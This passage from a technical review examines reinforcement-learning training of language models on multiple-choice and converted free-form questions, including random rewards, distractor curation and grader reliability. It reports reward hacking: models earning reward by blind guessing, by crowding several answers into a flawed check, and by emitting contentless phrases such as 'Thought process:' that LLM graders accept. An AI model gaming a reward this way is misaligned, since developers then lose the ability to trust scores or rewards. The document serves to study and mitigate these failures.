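Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run it. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training made code more common, and under the coin-flip reward the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

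Rewards assigned by coin flip can strengthen a habit even though the expected advantage of every response is zero, as it is for blind guesses. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The limit is often a fifth of the current value, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. This favours whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and runs got better or worse by chance.

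A model that guesses blindly among four options also gets a nearly random reward, 25% of the time. Shao and colleagues saw similar gains whether they gave the random reward 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Training on multiple-choice questions that are too hard could therefore raise a score by strengthening habits the model already has, though the effect may be larger or smaller than in free-form mathematics.

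The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards usually did not improve Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse. Behaviour learned before this training is therefore a less likely explanation for the results of AlphaMed, which is based on Llama, than for those of the Qwen models in Med-RLVR and CrossThink. A later study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), also concludes that this kind of training changes which outputs a model tends to produce. It found that the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors changed little.

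Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of such gains. They reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the reported starting scores with scores for the same models from Qwen's developers or standardised tests. The starting scores were much too low in most of the papers. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. The likely causes include unsuitable prompts, poor extraction of answers and tight limits on output length. Training can then raise the score just by adapting the model to these test conditions.

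Test conditions considerably affected scores in these studies. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' tests and 48.3% in Akter and colleagues' tests.

Comparisons between runs tested in the same way are safer. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding right answers raised scores by 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random, whatever the true baseline is. Rewarding right answers also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. A baseline that was too low can't explain the damage from training on MMLU, because it would make a loss look smaller.

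To find out what the answer key contributed, a developer can run the same training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also advise testing new rewards on more than one family of models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual outputs so that others can check the reasoning as well as the scores.

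## Removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as free-form questions

The simplest way to stop a model from earning rewards by picking options is to leave multiple-choice questions out of training. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on its January 2025 model, describes a training set that excludes multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. The team had noticed that even complex problems can have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can get them right through incorrect reasoning.

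Some free-form questions have the same weakness, so the team also prompted a model to guess the answers to those without any chain of thought, and dropped a question if any of eight guesses was right. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, as in a GRPO group of eight, so this test would drop most four-option questions even if the model knew nothing. It would drop 99.6% of true/false questions.

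The test doesn't distinguish guesses from knowledge. A model that has memorized which drug treats a bladder infection in pregnancy would probably name it within eight tries, and the question would be removed. This matters little in mathematics, where few answers come from memory, but it could remove many questions from a medical or legal exam.

### What developers do now

Guo and colleagues list ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 as another model whose developers discard or convert multiple-choice questions, though the report they cite is about a different ByteDance model, Seed1.5-VL. Other developers have kept multiple-choice questions, and NVIDIA's models and Aryabhata 2 were still being trained on them in 2026.

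Removing multiple-choice questions can waste a lot of data. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) collected 643,374 mathematics problems to build a training set for reinforcement learning. Of these, 117,018 (18%) were multiple-choice. In one set of competition problems, the share was 73%.

To find multiple-choice questions, Albalak and colleagues first deleted phrases such as "rectangle ABCD", then used a search pattern to find labels such as A, B, C and D in order. The pattern flagged 114,036 questions. They also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to classify each question, refining the prompt over five to eight rounds of manual checks. The model flagged 2,982 questions that the pattern had missed, and the pattern flagged 7,737 that the model had not. Some of these were probably false alarms, because the team preferred to remove too many questions rather than too few.

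### Rewriting a question step by step

Instead of discarding multiple-choice questions, a developer can turn them into free-form ones:

1. Find the questions that make no sense without their options, such as those containing "which of the following", and drop or rephrase them.
2. Delete the options and state what form the answer should take, such as a whole number or the name of a drug.
3. Check that the new question keeps all the necessary information and has only one correct answer.
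4. Have models try to solve it, and compare their answers with the key.

The third step is the hardest. The earlier question asked which animal lays eggs and gave the options dog, horse, whale and platypus. If the options are deleted, "a hen" is also correct, but it would be marked wrong because the answer key lists only the platypus. "Which mammal lays eggs?" is better, but echidnas also lay eggs. "Which mammal lays eggs and has a bill like a duck's?" has only one answer, but mentioning the bill makes that answer obvious.

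The question about the pregnant patient has a similar problem. Nitrofurantoin is the best of the four drugs listed, but without the list a doctor could reasonably suggest fosfomycin or cefalexin. The developer would have to accept several answers or ask a narrower question.

Albalak and colleagues automated the procedure with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The model first extracts the important facts, plans how to remove the options and selects an answer format. It then writes the new question. Next, it checks whether the rewrite changes, omits or adds information, whether it stands alone, and whether it still limits the solver to a few possible answers. A last step checks that nothing is missing from the output.

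One rewrite that passed was of the question "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?", which had the options 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210. The new version drops the options and says that the answer should be a single integer. Since 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, the answer is 77, which a model is unlikely to guess.

A rewrite that failed is more instructive. The original question gives two different positive numbers x₁ and x₂ and a number a between 0 and 1, and defines

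y₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) ÷ (1+a) and y₂ = (x₂ + ax₁) ÷ (1+a).

The original question asks whether x₁x₂ is greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂, or whether that depends on a. The rewrite asks for the same comparison and tells the solver to answer with >, < or =. The judging step rejected the rewrite because it was still effectively a multiple-choice question. A blind guess is also more likely to succeed on the rewrite, with a one in three chance instead of one in four.

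A developer could repair the question by asking for y₁y₂ − x₁x₂ in factored form. The answer is a(x₁−x₂)² ÷ (1+a)², which is always positive, so it also shows that y₁y₂ is greater than x₁x₂. A model is unlikely to guess this formula, but the checker would have to recognise other ways of writing it.

Many other free-form questions have answers that are easy to guess, such as small whole numbers or the most common disease with a given symptom. Kimi's test catches only some of them. If a model guesses the answer 20% of the time, the test has an 83% chance of catching the question in eight tries. If the model guesses it 5% of the time, the chance is 34%, so about two thirds of such questions would stay in the training set.

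### How many questions survive

After rewriting the questions, Albalak and colleagues had two Llama models attempt each one. The 8-billion-parameter model tried eight times and the 405-billion-parameter model three times. The researchers kept a question if at least one attempt matched the answer key, unless the smaller model was right all eight times. The remaining questions then went through the same filters as the rest of the dataset.

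| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Identified as multiple-choice | 117,018 |
| Passed the judging and verification steps | 88,983 |
| Passed the solving test | 48,698 |
| Passed the remaining filters | 47,010 |

The process removed 60% of the original questions. The solving test removed the most, probably including some good ones, because a question can fail the test either when the rewrite is faulty or when the question is too hard for both models. Still, the smaller model solves about half of the remaining questions less than 40% of the time, so many difficult ones are left. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model on the result, so *Big-Math* doesn't show whether training on the rewritten questions improves reasoning more than training on the originals.

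Rewriting can also add questions. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to convert questions from Chinese finance exams and made several new questions from the options of a single old one. In the paper's example, the new question keeps the necessary facts from the original and adds one of its options. The same approach would work for the question about the pregnant patient. The distractor doxycycline could become "Which class of antibiotics do doctors avoid in later pregnancy because it can discolour the child's teeth?", with the answer "tetracyclines".

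Pang and colleagues then checked that each new question made a single clear request, had an answer that was easy to compare with the key, was solvable, and contained all the context it needed. A question could still rely on well-known facts of the field, such as the content of a law.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 questions, most of them converted. Its accuracy on CFLUE, a financial benchmark, rose from 78.1% to 85.2% during this stage. CFLUE's knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so training without answer options apparently didn't prevent the model from doing well on questions that have them. The team did not train a second model on the unconverted questions for comparison, so the result doesn't show which format is better.

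### What conversion gained

Akter and colleagues, whose training on MMLU questions alone had made a model worse at mathematics, did make that comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a blend of six datasets in which about half the questions were multiple-choice. For a second run, they deleted the options and discarded questions that needed them. They also limited free-form answers to ten words so that a program could check them.

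| Benchmark | Mixed formats | All free-form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.18 | 74.61 | +1.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.81 | 54.36 | −0.45 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.07 | 39.09 | +1.02 |
| AGIEval | 59.99 | 59.30 | −0.69 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.54 | 29.16 | +2.62 |
| MATH-500 | 77.00 | 76.60 | −0.40 |
| AMC23 | 60.00 | 65.00 | +5.00 |
| Average | 55.66 | 56.87 | +1.21 |

Akter and colleagues attribute the 1.21-point gain to removing the advantage of guessing. The evidence for this is weak. Scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks, and more than half of the net gain comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so five points equal two problems. Without AMC23, the average gain is about 0.6 points. The rises on MMLU and SuperGPQA are more interesting, because both are multiple-choice tests and the free-form model was trained without answer options.

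Guo and colleagues tried three ways of converting the medical exam questions in MedQA, and compared them with training on the originals. These are average accuracies on five medical benchmarks:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple-choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, options deleted from the rest | 40.89 | 50.91 |
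| Questions rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |

Converting the questions to free-form made no difference or did slight harm with Qwen, and raised Llama's scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Having a model rewrite the questions worked no better than deleting the options, which is surprising given how badly deletion can go. Guo and colleagues got higher average scores with both models by keeping the options and improving the distractors.

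Four of the five benchmarks in that comparison are multiple-choice, which favours training with options. The fifth, PubMedQA, was a short-answer test here, but its answers are only "yes", "no" or "maybe". A proper free-form test might show a larger benefit from conversion, since conversion trains models to answer without options.

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, included such a test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AlphaMed questions in several formats, and converted four medical benchmarks to free-form questions with a language model. The last two columns score the same free-form answers in two ways:

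| Training format | Multiple-choice test | Free-form test, exact match | Free-form test, model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompted to reason | 31.2% | 8.5% | 43.4% |
| Multiple-choice | 39.3% | 10.0% | 46.3% |
| Short answer | 36.8% | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| Ranked list, rewarded by a model grader | 20.5% | 6.5% | 30.4% |

The model trained on multiple-choice questions did best on the free-form test, and the model trained on short answers did worst. But the short-answer run had a flawed check that accepted any response with the right answer somewhere in the box. The model learned to put several answers there, which the test grader penalised. The result therefore shows only that a weak check can cancel the advantage of free-form questions, not that they are worse for training.

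In the same tests, a 7-billion-parameter version of AlphaMed scored 40.5% with options but only 9.5% on the free-form questions, or 24.5% when prompted to reason. Both free-form scores are far below the 43% of the Qwen model that AlphaMed started from. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have missed this drop.

Training on multiple-choice questions doesn't always lower free-form accuracy, since the new run used the same questions as AlphaMed and kept its accuracy. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that AlphaMed's longer training or its lack of a layout reward could explain the difference. Neither explanation has much support, because doubling the training or dropping the layout reward changed little in their own experiments. Further training on short answers raised AlphaMed's free-form accuracy to 38.4%, recovering most of what it had lost.

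### What disappears with the options

Guo and colleagues object that converting questions to free-form removes the distractors, which experts often write to match common mistakes. In the question about 2010, a solver who forgets the factor 2 gets 75, and one who stops at the largest factor gets 67. Both numbers are among the options, so training penalises a model that picks either one.

Free-form training also penalises these mistakes if the model makes them on its own, but the model loses practice at rejecting plausible wrong answers that someone else proposes. That skill is useful when, for example, a user suggests a mistaken diagnosis, but probably less useful for solving mathematics problems.

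Guo and colleagues also warn that a rewrite can change a question's meaning or add invented details. *Big-Math* checks for this, but it uses the same Llama model to write and check each new question, so the model may miss its own errors.

### Right answers that the key rejects

A single letter is easy to grade, but free-form answers need a check that allows for different wording. In the medical comparison, the same free-form answers from the model trained on multiple-choice questions scored 10.0% by exact match and 46.3% with a model grader. If the grader was right, exact matching rejected more than three quarters of the correct answers, often because they were worded differently.

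Akter and colleagues had a similar problem even with multiple-choice questions. When the model had to give both the letter and the text of the option, it could lose the reward over a small change in wording. In a separate pair of runs, asking for only the letter raised the average score by 1.20 points. Switching to free-form questions had raised it by almost exactly as much, so a converted dataset with an unreliable check could easily end up no better than the original.

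Some answers don't match the key because the question has more than one right answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested this on 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had listed all the valid answers. A model answered each question in free form with a ranked list. For 233 questions, the list included the answer in the key. For 100 of these, it left out at least one other valid answer, and for another 55 it included several valid answers. So at least 155 of the 233 questions had more than one valid answer once the options were removed, although some of those answers may be different names for the same thing. For another 43 questions, the list included a valid answer but not the one in the key.

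Pang and colleagues first use a rule to compare each answer with the key, then use a language model to recheck long answers that the rule rejects. This recovers correct answers with unexpected wording, but the language model can also reward wrong ones.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Model graders can be easy to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them even though it had the reference answer.

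Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten responses without any content. These are the shares that the graders accepted as correct on a set of questions from many subjects:

| Grader | A blank space | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% |

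With Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, writing only "Thought process:" earns the reward far more often than a blind guess among four options. The model being trained can also learn to write it on every question, like the word "Certainly" in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. A developer who converts multiple-choice questions to stop guessing could therefore create a reward that is easier to exploit. Purpose-built graders are not always safer. One of them, General-Verifier, accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the problems in the mathematics dataset MATH.

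Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding extra examples of wrong answers to a grader's training data. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, which usually just announces what the solution will do, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on these examples together with 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted none of the ten empty responses on the questions in the table. On another dataset, it accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The extra examples didn't make the smaller grader too strict, as its verdicts on 500 ordinary answers closely matched people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

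Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt, so that it contains only the response and the reference answer, also helped considerably. Asking the grader to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, and larger graders were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones.

Results also depend on the grader's instructions and on which model does the grading. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified the instructions, the model being trained began to give vague answers or to group several together. Its training reward rose, but its score for ranking the right answer near the top of a list fell from 48.7% to 26.2%. Replacing the grader GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the free-form accuracy of the model trained on ranked lists from 30.4% to 43.2%, with no change to the training questions.

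## Keeping the options and making them harder to guess

A developer who keeps the options can still check answers by matching letters and use any distractors that experts based on common mistakes.

Writing distractors of this quality is laborious and still depends heavily on experts, according to *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026). The paper prompts a language model with similar questions as examples and has it write a rationale along with each distractor. This method worked better than other recent generators on six benchmarks, but the paper did not train a model on the generated distractors.

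In the formula given earlier, guessing earns less reward when a question has more options or when its wrong options are more tempting. Guo and colleagues tested both changes in training.

### How many options to use

Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set 1,413 aside for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and drawing distractors at random. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on all five. These are the accuracies on the shortest and longest tests, in per cent:

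| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Llama did best on every test when it had trained with the same number of options as the test, and Qwen2 did so on three of the five. Training with more options did not generally improve scores. Averaged over all five tests, Llama scored highest after training with six options (66.06%) and Qwen2 after training with four (59.20%). Training on a random mix of all five formats came close to both (66.02% and 58.76%), so the mix is a reasonable choice when the developer doesn't know the test format.

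Guo and colleagues also conclude that training with too few options usually does more harm than training with too many, though they note that this depends on the model. They divide each difference by the spread of scores on that test. In percentage points, the pattern holds only for Llama. Compared with training on the matching format, Llama loses 6.2 points when it trains on two options and is tested on ten, and 3.3 points when it trains on ten and is tested on two. Qwen2 loses 3.4 and 8.9 points in the same two cases.

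Some of this loss has little to do with reasoning, because after two-option training both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although the right answers were spread evenly over the ten letters. The problem persists in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Two-option training raised its two-option score from 81.9% to 86.1% but its ten-option score by only 0.3 points. Ten-option training raised its two-option score by 1.9 points and its ten-option score by 5.3 points.

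If the training questions have too few options, a model can write more. Guo and colleagues cut the questions to two options and had each model add options to bring them back to ten before training. On the ten-option test, this raised Llama from 52.44% to 56.12%, short of the 58.61% it reached with the original options. Qwen2 rose from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above its score with the original options. Options written by much larger models worked about equally well.

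Matching the number of options is good advice for a benchmark, but this experiment had no free-form test, so it doesn't show how matching affects users.

### How tempting the distractors are

To measure a distractor's strength, Guo and colleagues sample eight answers from a model and calculate what share of its wrong answers went to that distractor. If the model is wrong three times on the question about the pregnant patient and picks ampicillin twice, ampicillin has a strength of two thirds. The measure doesn't reflect how often the model is wrong. If the model makes only one mistake in eight attempts, the distractor it picked has the maximum strength of 1, and if it makes no mistakes, every distractor has a strength of zero.

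They then cut each MMLU-Pro question to the right answer and one distractor, chosen by its strength for the model about to be trained. All the scores below come from the ten-option test:

| Distractors kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| One at random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Only the strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| All nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

The strongest distractor beat the weakest by 3.9 points for Llama and 7.1 for Qwen2. But it beat a random one by less than a point, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding very weak distractors. Choosing the distractor most likely to mislead DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, worked slightly worse than choosing at random. An option that misleads one model may be easy for another to reject.

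The training records help explain the damage from weak distractors. With these distractors, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and such questions give GRPO no training signal. The responses also became shorter. With the strongest distractor, the model answered fewer questions correctly in every rollout, and its responses stayed longer, as they did with all ten options. This fits the earlier finding that models drop their written reasoning when they can earn the reward without it.

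### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues turned these results into a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC). It leaves the stem and the right answer unchanged and improves the distractors in rounds:

1. Have the model that is about to be trained answer the question several times, and keep only the distractors that it picks at least once.
2. Have a generator, normally Qwen2.5-32B, write candidates for the empty places.
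3. Ask a language model whether a candidate means the same as the right answer, and reject it if so.
4. Test the remaining candidates on the model, and keep those that it picks at least once.
5. Once every place is filled, write a rival to the weakest distractor and swap it in only if it proves stronger.
6. After seven rounds, choose the version with the most working distractors. If several tie, take the one with the lowest accuracy, and fill any remaining gaps with original distractors.

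For about 10,000 MedQA questions, the whole process took about an hour and a half on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. It is fast partly because the model gives only a letter, without reasoning first, when IDC tests a distractor. IDC therefore finds options that mislead the model when it answers immediately, and these may not be the ones that mislead it when it reasons first.

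The models trained on curated MedQA questions did better on nearly every medical benchmark than those trained on the originals (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Qwen2, original | Qwen2, curated | Llama, original | Llama, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.25 | 49.80 | 62.14 | 66.14 |
| SuperGPQA, clinical | 25.53 | 27.91 | 33.58 | 35.71 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 46.21 | 49.51 | 57.46 | 60.76 |
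| MedXpertQA | 10.98 | 11.88 | 16.29 | 19.31 |
| PubMedQA | 72.50 | 74.00 | 77.80 | 77.60 |
| Average | 40.89 | 42.62 | 49.45 | 51.90 |

Curation adds an average of 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama. The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are larger because their baseline is the untrained models.

Guo and colleagues also report averages over three runs, but the baseline scores in that comparison seem to be wrong. On every benchmark, the scores listed for training on the original questions are within about 0.1 points of the untrained models' scores. For example, Llama's MedQA score after this training is listed as 59.01%, but the main results give 62.14%, up from 59.07% before training. The repeated runs therefore don't establish IDC's advantage over training on the original questions. They do show that IDC's average varies little from run to run, with a standard deviation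 of 0.24 points, so gains of 1.7 and 2.5 points are unlikely to be pure chance.

Using a stronger model to write the distractors brought no clear advantage. Llama averaged 52.49% when it wrote its own distractors, higher than when Qwen2.5-32B wrote them, and Qwen2 reached 42.39% with its own. Replacing all three distractors at once without testing them worked worse than the gradual procedure.

### When a distractor is also right

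IDC looks for options that the model often chooses, which can include a second right answer. Guo and colleagues found that for 222 of 5,000 MedQA questions (4.44%), the generator had written at least one candidate equivalent to the right answer. The two were typically different names for the same thing, such as vitamin B1 and thiamine. The check in step 3 caught these candidates, and IDC replaced them.

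The check doesn't catch a new option that is a different but also defensible answer, because it is designed to reject a candidate only if it is completely identical in meaning to the right answer. If the generator proposed fosfomycin, another reasonable treatment for the pregnant patient, it would pass because it is a different drug from nitrofurantoin. A well-informed model might choose fosfomycin often, so IDC would count it as a strong distractor, and training would penalize sound reasoning. The real share of questions with a second defensible answer could therefore be higher than 4.44%, and a medical or legal dataset would need an expert to review a sample of the new options.

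The paper's worked example raises further doubts. Five days after treatment for a heart attack, a man feels dizzy, and a catheter measurement shows too much oxygen in the artery leading to the lungs. This points to a tear in the wall between the heart's lower chambers, so the correct answer is the harsh murmur it causes. At first, the model chose this answer every time. The paper lists three distractors as new and effective after four successful rounds, but they are identical to the question's original three. The generator's notes also wrongly attribute the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve. The repeated options may be a mistake in preparing the appendix, but the example can't show what curation improved.

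### Whether fewer guesses earn a reward

To see whether better options reduce undeserved rewards, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the answers and reasoning in sampled responses, and people then checked its verdicts. The spurious reward rates below are shares of all responses, not just of correct ones:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 options, MMLU-Pro | 24.1% | 9.5% |
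| From original to curated distractors, MedQA | 26.0% | 11.0% |

These falls are large compared with the sampling error for 400 and 200 annotated pairs of responses. But some of the decline comes from the questions getting harder, which makes right answers of every kind less common. If accuracy was about 79% with two options and 54% with ten, the averages for the two models after training on the matching format, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning would fall from about 31% to 17%. That is a smaller drop than the one in the table.

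A lower spurious rate doesn't guarantee a better model either. Training with ten options instead of two cut the rate by more than half, but Qwen2's average over the five test formats barely changed (from 58.86% to 58.75%), while Llama's rose from 63.06% to 65.78%.

Most of the evidence for IDC comes from medical questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024. Qwen2.5-14B gained a little over a point on the medical benchmarks. On law questions, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 71.1% over three runs, but the test had only about 100 questions, so the gain amounts to about three questions. A much stronger model would seldom choose a distractor, leaving IDC with little to measure. Guo and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which models will write effective distractors.

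Harder options may also stop working as models improve. Raman and colleagues compared options-only scores on MMLU with those on MMLU-Pro, which has more options and is meant to be harder. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but ordinary models, which lack reasoning training, still generally scored 0.05 to 0.10 on it. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than ordinary models did on MMLU, and two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Curated questions should get the same options-only test, because the exam writer wrote the right answer and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal which is right.

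### Adding options to tasks that had none

Some developers even turn free-form tasks into multiple-choice questions, because RLVR can't train a model on a task that no program can grade or that the model never solves. Adding options makes these tasks trainable, but it also lets the model guess the answer.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) starts with text that is hard to check, such as proofs and textbook explanations. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a passage and writes wrong alternatives of similar style and length, and the model has to pick the missing steps. This produced more than 700,000 tasks. The researchers decided against a free-form version because the model they tested tended to ignore the gap and try to solve the whole problem from scratch, and it failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks.

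With three options, most of the mathematics tasks were too easy, because the model could look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, the model had both successes and failures across 16 rollouts on over 70% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues treat these mixed results as a useful training signal, but blind guessing among nine options would also produce mixed results 85% of the time.

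The results on other tests are more persuasive because most of those tests had no answer options. Adding the new tasks to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 71.7% to 73.8%. Continuing with only the old data lowered the average to 70.4%, though that run was shorter (156 steps compared with 270).

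#### Choosing the better of two responses

Creative writing and advice have no answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses existing datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Its method, VMR-RLVR, shows the model both responses in random order and rewards it for picking the preferred one.

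Blind guessing succeeds half the time here. The random order keeps a fixed preference for A or B from raising accuracy, and the team removed questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Neither measure removes questions on which the model only guesses. With the 16 rollouts per question used in this training, nearly every such question produces a mix of right and wrong answers and therefore an update.

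Training on these choices alone also kept the model's final responses very short, so the team added ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, with a weight of 0.1. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model then averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks for writing, chat and following instructions, compared with 37.47 after training with the reward model alone. Nearly half of this gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.3 points over the same kind of baseline, and a model without reasoning training gained only 0.5. Since the benchmarks are free-form, the models learned something useful from the choices, but the scores can't be used to tell how many choices were guesses.

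For the same kind of task, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations for their choices with critiques written by people. Right choices came with flawed explanations in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge responses. This mismatch was very rare on free-form mathematics. The percentages may be somewhat high, because an explanation can be valid without matching the points a person raised.

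#### Options as a temporary aid

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses options only until the model can answer without them. It starts with mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed in all 64 attempts, and keeps 958 for which GPT-5.4 agreed with the answer key. Each problem has four versions of increasing difficulty: four options, ten options, a partly hidden answer such as "2_" for 21, and the original free-form question. A problem moves to the next version when at least four of its eight rollouts are correct.

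The model must write out the value of the answer instead of its letter. This keeps it from learning to answer with a letter, but it can still guess by copying a value from the list at random. Guessing is probably common at first. Accuracy on the four-option versions was 33.8% before training, and if the model solved some problems and guessed blindly on the rest, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

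Problems are less likely to advance by luck at the later levels. Blind guessing gets at least four of eight rollouts right 11% of the time with four options, but only 0.5% of the time with ten. The last level gives no options to guess from. However, a problem that the model can't solve may stay at the four-option level for a long time, where lucky guesses still earn rewards.

On 192 separate problems that the Qwen model had also failed in all 64 attempts, this training raised Qwen's accuracy from 0% to 10.1% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's from 0% to 8.6%. Llama's result is clearer because ordinary GRPO on the free-form problems left it at 0%, while Qwen reached 6.4% that way, perhaps for the same reasons that random rewards improve Qwen models. The average over six benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 40.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 17.7% for Llama, although Qwen lost 1.4 points on AIME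 2025.

Multiple-choice questions alone would probably not have done this. In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to different versions of the problems and tested it on 452 olympiad-level problems without options. The model scored 15.7% before training, 14.8% after training on the four-option versions and 16.2% after training on the partly hidden answers. Training on both together raised the score to 18.4%.

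## Shuffling options and rewarding consistent answers

Better distractors don't stop a model from favouring a letter or a place in the list. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3-mini is asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. When the options are listed as heat, light, solar and electrical, the model correctly answers A. When they are rotated so that light, solar or electrical comes first, it still answers A, which is now wrong. The content has some influence, since heat keeps 32% to 44% of the probability in the rotated versions, but the first option gets the rest.

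Developers use shuffling against such habits in three ways:

- They shuffle each question's options once, before training.
- They ask the same question in several orders during training and reward answers that agree.
- They keep the reasoning that the model wrote for one order, shuffle the options, and have the model answer again from the same reasoning.

### What shuffling can catch

Shuffling the options once prevents a model from scoring above chance by always choosing the same letter. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) turns 1,266 grade-school mathematics problems into two sets of four-option questions. One set spreads the right answers over the four letters, and the other always puts them at A. Every label in the second set is correct, but a model that always answers A would earn every reward.

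Shuffling the options only once leaves each question with a fixed order, so a model that sees the question repeatedly can memorise the correct letter. Reshuffling on each pass through the data would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

Asking a question in two independent orders, and rewarding the model only if it is right both times, also makes luck rarer. For four options, the chances of a reward are:

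| How the model answers | One order | Both of two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 6.25% (1/16) |
| Always picks A | 25% | 6.25% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the longest option, which is right | 100% | 100% |
| Reasons soundly, with 5% slips | 95% | 90% |

Shuffling doesn't catch a model that picks the same text in every order, whether by elimination or by guessing from the wording. In the earlier example, flawed reasoning led to the right option 42.5% of the time, with 30 points from a preference for the right text and 12.5 from blind guessing. If each rollout uses the same kind of reasoning in both orders, requiring a right answer in both leaves the 30 points unchanged and cuts the 12.5 to about 3.

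*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test in which three models answered 400 legal questions with the stems hidden and the right option placed in each of the four positions in turn. Their average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the result for a single order, so the models were using something in the text of the options.

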